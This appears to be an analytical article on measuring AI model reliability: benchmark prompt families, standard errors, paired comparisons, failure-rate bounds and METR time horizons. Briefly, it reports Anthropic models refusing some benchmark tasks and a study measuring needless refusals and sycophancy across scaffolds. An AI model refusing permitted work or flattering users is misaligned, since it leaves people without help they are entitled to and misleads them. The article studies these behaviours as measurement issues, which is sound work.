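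In 61% to 85% of the families where one of the top 12 models had any failure, all the failures were on one of the four prompts, and the model solved the other three on every run. A model that could not count objects at all would instead fail all four prompts in a counting family. Kelly and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.09 to 0.20 between prompts in the same family, where 0 means no link and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together.

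The team concludes that leading models rarely fail these tasks because they lack the underlying ability. That is right if "ability" means being able to count or read text in general. But part of the team's evidence is the near-perfect family pass@4, which a model can achieve by solving one version out of four. On the 11 prompts that Astra failed every time, there is no sign that it could have succeeded. (Six failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 39%.)

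More likely, the models have these skills only up to a certain difficulty. A model may count separate keys correctly but miscount keys that overlap on a ring. This would also explain why different models often fail the same prompt. In families where at least three models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of failed runs on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which had 78 failures in 108 runs. The other three prompts together had 11 failures in 324 runs.

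A wrong reference answer could also produce this pattern. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (2026) audited six physics benchmarks and attributed 63% of the error cases its experts examined to faults in the benchmarks. Kelly and colleagues had checked the spatial family by hand and found its answers unambiguous. Claude Fable 5.2 also reviewed the failures of all 18 models and flagged only 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly right. A few faulty prompts could still affect the top scores, since each family is worth 0.7 points. On the 18 reasoning and language families, three models tied for the highest score, 88.9%, which is equivalent to 16 families. Either two very tricky families or two with wrong reference answers would explain this.

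Fable 5.2 classified the cause of one failed response for each combination of model and prompt. It attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. The largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In 40% of the cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, which fits a skill that fails near its limit. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the classification and chose the same cause in 84% of cases.

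These shares reflect weaker models more than leading ones, because the two weakest models gave a third of all the wrong answers. Opus 5.5 had a family pass^4 of 51.5% on vision tasks and 75.2% on mathematical and rule-based tasks. Astra scored 90.2% on vision tasks and about the same on spatial tasks and on reasoning and language.

Extra reasoning helped much more with text than with images. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-based tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Its text failures at low effort were therefore mostly slips that more careful work could prevent. If a model misreads an image, reasoning longer from that misreading is unlikely to help.

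### How selection and scoring affect the results

Every prompt is in the benchmark because at least one model failed it, so Opus 5.5, which scored 63.0%, is probably unreliable on far fewer than 37% of simple everyday tasks. The selection was less directly unfair to the ranked models, because 16 of the 18 came out after the team had finished collecting prompts. But six of the seven models used to screen the variants came from Google or Anthropic, and the other came from OpenAI. If models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, this would make the benchmark slightly harder for Google's and Anthropic's newer models, which might have helped OpenAI take three of the top four places.

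The selection also makes the prompts in a family look less alike. The benchmark excluded seeds that models always solved and variants that all seven screening models solved on every run. When the team had to drop a variant and the audit had flagged none, it dropped the one that models solved most often. Families with both very easy and very hard versions were therefore less likely to remain intact, although the surviving variants could still differ in difficulty.

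Refusals count as failures, even though a refusal is weak evidence of whether the model could have solved the task. Only Anthropic's models refused. Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of runs, and counting those runs as correct, along with the few that hit the output limit, would raise its family pass^4 from 63.0% to 67.4%. The same adjustment would raise Fable 5.2 from 73.7% to 76.9%. Counting refusals as failures is reasonable for measuring usefulness, but the adjusted figures are better for judging skill. The adjustment would change the ranking only by swapping three pairs of neighboring models.

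Requiring 16 successes also makes small differences look large. Opus trails Astra by 6.6 points on single runs and by 29.4 points on families. The relative difference in failures grows much less. Opus fails about 3.9 times as often as Astra on single runs, and its loss on families is about 4.9 times as large. Much of the wider point gap arises because both models fail more often when 16 successes are required.

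Most of Opus's drop comes from requiring success on four different prompts rather than from repeating each one. If its failures on different prompts were unrelated, Opus would succeed on all four about 69% of the time when running each prompt once. Requiring four successes on each prompt lowers this to 59%.

The difference between Astra and Opus is too large to be due to the choice of families, since their 95% intervals are ±4.3 and ±7.6 points. Many of the other rankings are less certain. For example, GPT-6.2 Sol in second place and Gemini 4 Carbon in fifth differ by 6.4 points, and each has an interval of at least ±5 points.

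### Are people more reliable?

Four people answered each seed using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. On the 136 seeds in the final benchmark, 90.8% of their answers were right, close to Opus 5.5's 91.2% on single runs of all prompts. All four people were right on 86 seeds, or 63.2%, almost the same as Opus's family pass^4. These similarities do not show that people and Opus are equally reliable.

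The people answered only the seeds, once each, so the results show how often different people agree with the reference answer, not how consistent any one person is. The closest equivalent for AI would be to run four different models once each on a seed. No one tested whether the same person could solve all four prompts in a family four times each. If people's errors were independent and equally likely, a person would have a 21% chance of getting all 16 answers right, but the same assumption greatly underestimated how often the models did so.

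Selection also raised the human score. The team kept a seed only if at least three of the four people had solved it, so the score could not fall below 75%. On all 315 candidate seeds, before this filter and the audit, people scored 80.3%. Four new people trying the final seeds would probably score below 90.8%, because some seeds passed the filter by luck. Selection lowered the models' scores, because the team looked for prompts that models failed.

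People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Models had trouble counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people. The seeds that all four people solved were no easier for the models, which were right in 89% of runs on those seeds and 93% on the others. A company therefore cannot judge how reliably a model will do a task from how easy the task seems to its staff.

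## What repeated runs show about tasks that were not tested

Most of the work a company gives a model will be neither a benchmark task nor an altered version of one. To predict how the model will do on that work, an evaluator has to treat the tested tasks as a sample from a larger pool. Wang gives the example of two models that would each repeat their own answers on every run, one of which answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and the other 52. The second is certainly better on these 100 questions, but another 100 from the same pool could easily reverse the order, because the number a 50% model gets right varies between samples with a standard deviation of 5.

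### How far more runs can sharpen a score

Suppose an evaluator picks N tasks at random from a large pool and makes K runs on each. The variance of the measured average accuracy is

(variance of the success rates) / N + (mean of p(1 − p)) / (N × K).

The first term is the variation between tasks, and the second is the noise within tasks. Only the second shrinks as K grows. The square root of their sum is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the model's average over the whole pool.

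Model A has a success rate of 0.5 on every task, so its first term is zero. With 100 tasks and one run on each, the second term is 0.25/100 = 0.0025, and the standard error is 0.05, or 5 points. Ten runs on each task reduce it to 1.6 points. Model B solves the same half of the tasks on every run and never solves the rest, so its second term is zero. Its success rates have a variance of 0.25, which gives a standard error of 5 points no matter how many times the evaluator runs each task.

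| Standard error with 100 tasks | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on these tasks, one run each | 5.0 points | 0 | 3.2 points |
| Average on these tasks, ten runs each | 1.6 points | 0 | 1.0 point |
| Average on the whole pool, one run each | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Average on the whole pool, ten runs each | 1.6 points | 5.0 points | 4.0 points |

With one run per task, all three models have the same standard error for the whole pool, because the two variance terms add up to a(1 − a)/N, where a is average accuracy, regardless of how success rates vary across tasks. One run per task is therefore enough to estimate the score's uncertainty, but not to tell whether more runs would reduce it.

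Only more tasks can make a perfectly consistent model's score more precise. Model B would need 2,500 tasks for a standard error of 1 point, while Model A could reach the same precision with 100 tasks and 25 runs on each. If tasks were free, an evaluator with a budget for 1,000 runs should use 1,000 different tasks, which would give a standard error of 1.6 points for all three models. But a new task can cost far more than another run, especially if people have to write it, check it and time themselves doing it.

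Some published error bars leave out between-task variation. If an evaluator runs the benchmark several times and reports the spread of the scores, Model B's error bar will be zero. Wang criticizes the developers of Terminal-Bench for basing their confidence intervals on within-task noise alone. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, so a perfectly consistent model that scored 65% on it would still have a standard error of about 5 points from between-task variation.

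The spread of total scores is also a poor measure of within-task noise. Five passes over 100 questions give only five totals, but they give 100 separate estimates of the noise, one from each question's results. In a simulation of this case, Wang found that the variance of the noise estimate was about 500 times larger when it came from the totals than when it came from the per-question results.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

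Much of the between-task variation cancels out when the aim is to find the better of two models. If both find the same tasks hard, a lucky sample of easy tasks raises both scores. A paired comparison makes use of this by taking the difference between the two models on each task. The variance of that difference is

variance for the first model + variance for the second − 2 × their covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the two succeed on the same tasks. Two models that always solve the same half of the pool each have a standard error of 5 points with 100 tasks, but the difference between them has a standard error of zero.

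Wang, a researcher at Meta, applied this method to more than 100,000 pairs of models, using millions of answers from many benchmarks. The data included about 1,000 answers per model and question for MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and one attempt per task from each system on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference between two similar models was usually close to √(a(1 − a)/N), where a is their accuracy and N is the number of questions. This formula gives a quick check on published rankings. For two models that score about 50% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4.4 points could easily be due to chance.

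Where the data included repeated answers, the within-task noise in the difference between two models' scores was usually larger than the between-task variation. On MATH500, the between-task part of the standard error was typically less than half the within-task part. Pairing and repetition therefore work best together. With two models at about 50% on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, an unpaired comparison of single answers can detect a difference of at least 11 points. Pairing alone or averaging many answers alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

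The gain can be even larger for two versions of one model. Wang compared two training runs that began from the same coding model and tested them on SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference, but in a paired analysis one run led by 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging results over five consecutive stages of training raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors, which would rarely occur by chance.

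CoworkerBench, the benchmark of simulated workdays, shows the same pattern in a weaker form. Its split between interaction and run-to-run noise implies that, for two typical models with one run per task, the between-task part of the standard error is about three-quarters of the within-task part. Unlimited runs per task would therefore reduce the standard error of a comparison by only about 40%. The reduction is probably this small because the benchmark's models come from several companies and differ more in their strengths than two versions of one model do.

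Wang's finding supports repeating runs when comparing similar models, but it doesn't show that repeated runs can replace new tasks when scoring one model. Wang also found that per-task success rates tend to follow a U-shaped distribution in which half the variance of a single answer comes from differences between tasks. For a model with this distribution that scores 50% on 100 tasks, unlimited runs would reduce the standard error only from 5 points to 3.5. The balance of within-task and between-task variance also depends on the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what programs do, within-task variance was larger at a temperature of 0.8, but between-task variance was larger at 0.2.

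A difference between models can also be certain but unimportant. In another of Wang's examples, one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another has a 61% chance. With enough runs, we can be certain that the second is better, but majority voting over many answers to each question would bring both to 100%.

### What a perfect record proves

For work that demands high reliability, the useful figure is the share of new tasks on which a model will fail. Suppose that this failure rate is q. The model will then pass all of N randomly chosen tasks with probability (1 − q)^N. The highest failure rate that still gives a perfect record 5% of the time is the solution of

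(1 − q)^N = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large N the answer is close to 3/N.

| Different tasks passed without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The sample size is the number of different tasks, and repeated runs do not add to it. Suppose a model always fails 2% of the tasks in a pool and always solves the rest. A random sample of 100 tasks has a 13% chance of including none that the model fails. In that case, the model will pass all 1,000 runs if the evaluator runs each task ten times, and it would still pass every run with a hundred repeats. By contrast, a model with a 2% chance of failing on each run, whatever the task, has about a two-in-a-billion chance of passing all 1,000.

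Repeated runs can rule out frequent random errors, but not untested tasks that the model would fail every time. Such consistent failures may be the larger risk with the best models. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra failed 14 prompts at least once, and it failed 11 of those on every run.

The bound is also too optimistic if the tasks resemble one another. METR's set of 228 software tasks, for example, falls into 79 families. If an agent always passed or failed all the tasks in a family together, a perfect record on all 228 would put the upper bound on its failure rate at nearly 4%, not 1.3%. And the bound applies only to the pool that the tasks came from. A company that tests an agent on last year's customer requests learns little about how it will handle new kinds of requests.

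### Why METR reports no 99% time horizon

A time horizon is the task length at which a model has a given chance of success. METR publishes time horizons for success rates of 50% and 80% but not 99%. METR explains that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time reliably. Faulty tasks and small choices in the analysis would also affect the result much more.

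Simple arithmetic supports this decision. To show that a model succeeds on at least 99% of tasks of about one length, METR would need to see it complete roughly 300 such tasks without a failure. METR has only 228 tasks in all, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours. One faulty task among 50 would also limit even a perfect model to 98%.

METR could still calculate a 99% horizon from the curve that it fits to each model's results. If h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, the horizon for a success rate p is

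h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

An experiment by METR shows how fragile the result would be. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. From these figures, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. METR then refitted the curve as if Opus had passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, although it had failed some of them. The curve became steeper, which raised the 80% horizon to just over two hours but lowered the 50% horizon to nine hours, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The formula now gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, more than ten times the earlier figure, because some failures on easy tasks were counted as passes.

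The curve also assumes that the difficulty of a task rises steadily with the logarithm of its length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models by fitting a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Difficulty for the models barely rose across tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, though it rose steadily outside that range. The assumption therefore fails on some of the short tasks that matter most for a 99% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian also define a horizon as a property of both the model and the pool of tasks, so the same model would have a different horizon on a different pool.

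METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates. That is a reasonable guess, but a user can't work out from it how long a task a model can do with 99% reliability today. The trend is also uncertain over longer periods. According to *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, four growth curves fit METR's data equally well but lead to different forecasts.

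METR has since added new tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and report that the models' abilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as much longer than the old ones, and some of them as more open-ended. Longer tasks help METR measure the 50% horizons of the strongest models, but measuring a 99% horizon would require more short tasks.

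### Two attempts to extrapolate

Without direct measurements, one can try to calculate high-reliability horizons from a theory of why agents fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. This would happen if a long task were a chain of small steps and one failed step ruined the whole. The success rate on a task of length t would then be

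0.5^(t/h),

so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The horizon for a success rate p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5), which makes the 99% horizon about 1/70 of the 50% horizon. At the growth rate of the time, with horizons doubling every seven months, Ord estimated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

The theory fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve, although Ord made that comparison by eye. The human results did not fit it. People succeeded on half of the 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, or that the human results mixed people of different ability.

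Ord later withdrew the assumption for AI agents as well. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, k, and changes the success rate to

0.5^((t/h)^k).

When k is 1, this is the original theory. When k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. For a given 50% horizon, a lower k means a higher success rate on very long tasks and a lower one on short tasks, so the 99% horizon is shorter.

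The table compares the predictions for a model with a 50% horizon of two hours. METR's curve in the table has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is roughly the ratio METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Success rate required | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 5 minutes | 13 minutes |
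| 99% | 1 minute 44 seconds | 6 seconds | 1 minute 13 seconds |
| 99.9% | 10 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 7 seconds |

The three columns are within a factor of about two at 80%, where there is plenty of data, but differ by a factor of 17 at 99%. No person could do a task in 0.1 seconds, so the curve that gives that figure can't hold so far from the data. Ord reports that the falling-rate curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that METR's curve fits slightly better. When METR tested how well various curves predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fitting, these two did about equally well. Ord slightly prefers the falling-rate curve because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

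Results on individual tasks also count against the simplest version of Ord's theory. If every minute carried the same risk on every task, GPT-5 would succeed about half the time on each task near its horizon and would pass all six runs on only about 2% of those tasks. It passed all six on about a third. Some tasks must therefore be much riskier per minute than others. Ord noted in 2025 that such a mixture would make the failure rate appear to fall as tasks get longer, because the long tasks an agent still completes are mostly the less risky ones. An agent could therefore have a k of 0.6 across all the tasks even if its risk stayed constant within each one.

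### Other kinds of work

All these calculations assume that new tasks come from the same pool as the old ones. When they do not, performance can change a lot. METR (2026) reports that time horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them met Epoch's standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its index of general capability.

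Consistency might carry over to untested tasks better than accuracy does if it reflected a general habit of working in the same way. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, looked for such a habit in 9,191 records of agents working on software tasks. They described each run by 12 features, such as the number of steps and the share of steps spent editing files, and trained a program to predict success from them. For every run, they then recorded how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction. Two runs counted as similar if the same features pushed the prediction in the same direction. An average similarity of 1 means all runs had the same pattern, and one near 0 means they had little in common.

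| Agent | Similarity across all runs | Similarity between runs of the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama, 405 billion parameters | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Each of the three Llama agents behaved fairly similarly when it repeated a task but showed almost no common pattern across different tasks. Banerjee and Raichura conclude that consistency within a task and consistency across tasks are separate properties, and that tests which only repeat the same task can't detect consistency across tasks. The two Claude agents did not show the same difference, so it isn't a general feature of agents.

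The result is weak evidence about whether success carries over to untested tasks. A good agent should behave differently on different tasks, and an agent that failed every task in the same way would score close to 1. The prediction program was also weak, rating a successful run above a failed one only 69% of the time. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly, the large gap between the Claude and Llama agents disappeared. All the Llama agents used the same scaffold, which could explain part of their pattern, and all the models are now old.

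Two benchmarks described earlier allow a more direct check with recent models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had similar average accuracies on both CWE-bench, where agents repair security flaws, and CoworkerBench. Opus was three points ahead on CWE-bench, and Astra was three points ahead on CoworkerBench. Of the tasks each model solved at least once, the table shows the share it solved every time.

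| Model | CWE-bench, four runs | CoworkerBench, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 34% |

Astra was the more consistent model on both tests, which suggests that consistency carries over to some extent. But the size of its lead differed between them, and Opus was half as consistent on CoworkerBench as on the security test, even though CoworkerBench required fewer successes in a row. A company could not have predicted Opus's consistency in office work from its record on security flaws.

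The same question about model rankings applies to safety tests. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks that measure social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 graded responses. Gringras estimated a generalizability coefficient, G, for the models' combined safety scores. A G of 1 would mean that the scores reflect stable differences between the models, and a G of 0 would mean that the differences depend entirely on which tests the evaluator used.

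The estimate was 0.251, which suggests that a model's standing on one set of safety tests poorly predicts its standing on another. But the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.879, so the data are consistent with almost anything from no stable differences between models to large ones. More responses to the same questions would barely narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes mainly from having only six models and four benchmarks. Gringras concludes only that a single combined score should not decide whether a company releases a model, and the evidence supports that.

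There is firmer evidence that a change of set-up can alter a model's standing. One of the scaffolds split each question into parts for several copies of the model and usually dropped the multiple-choice options. On the same sycophancy questions, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Repeating the questions any number of times without the scaffold would not have revealed either change.
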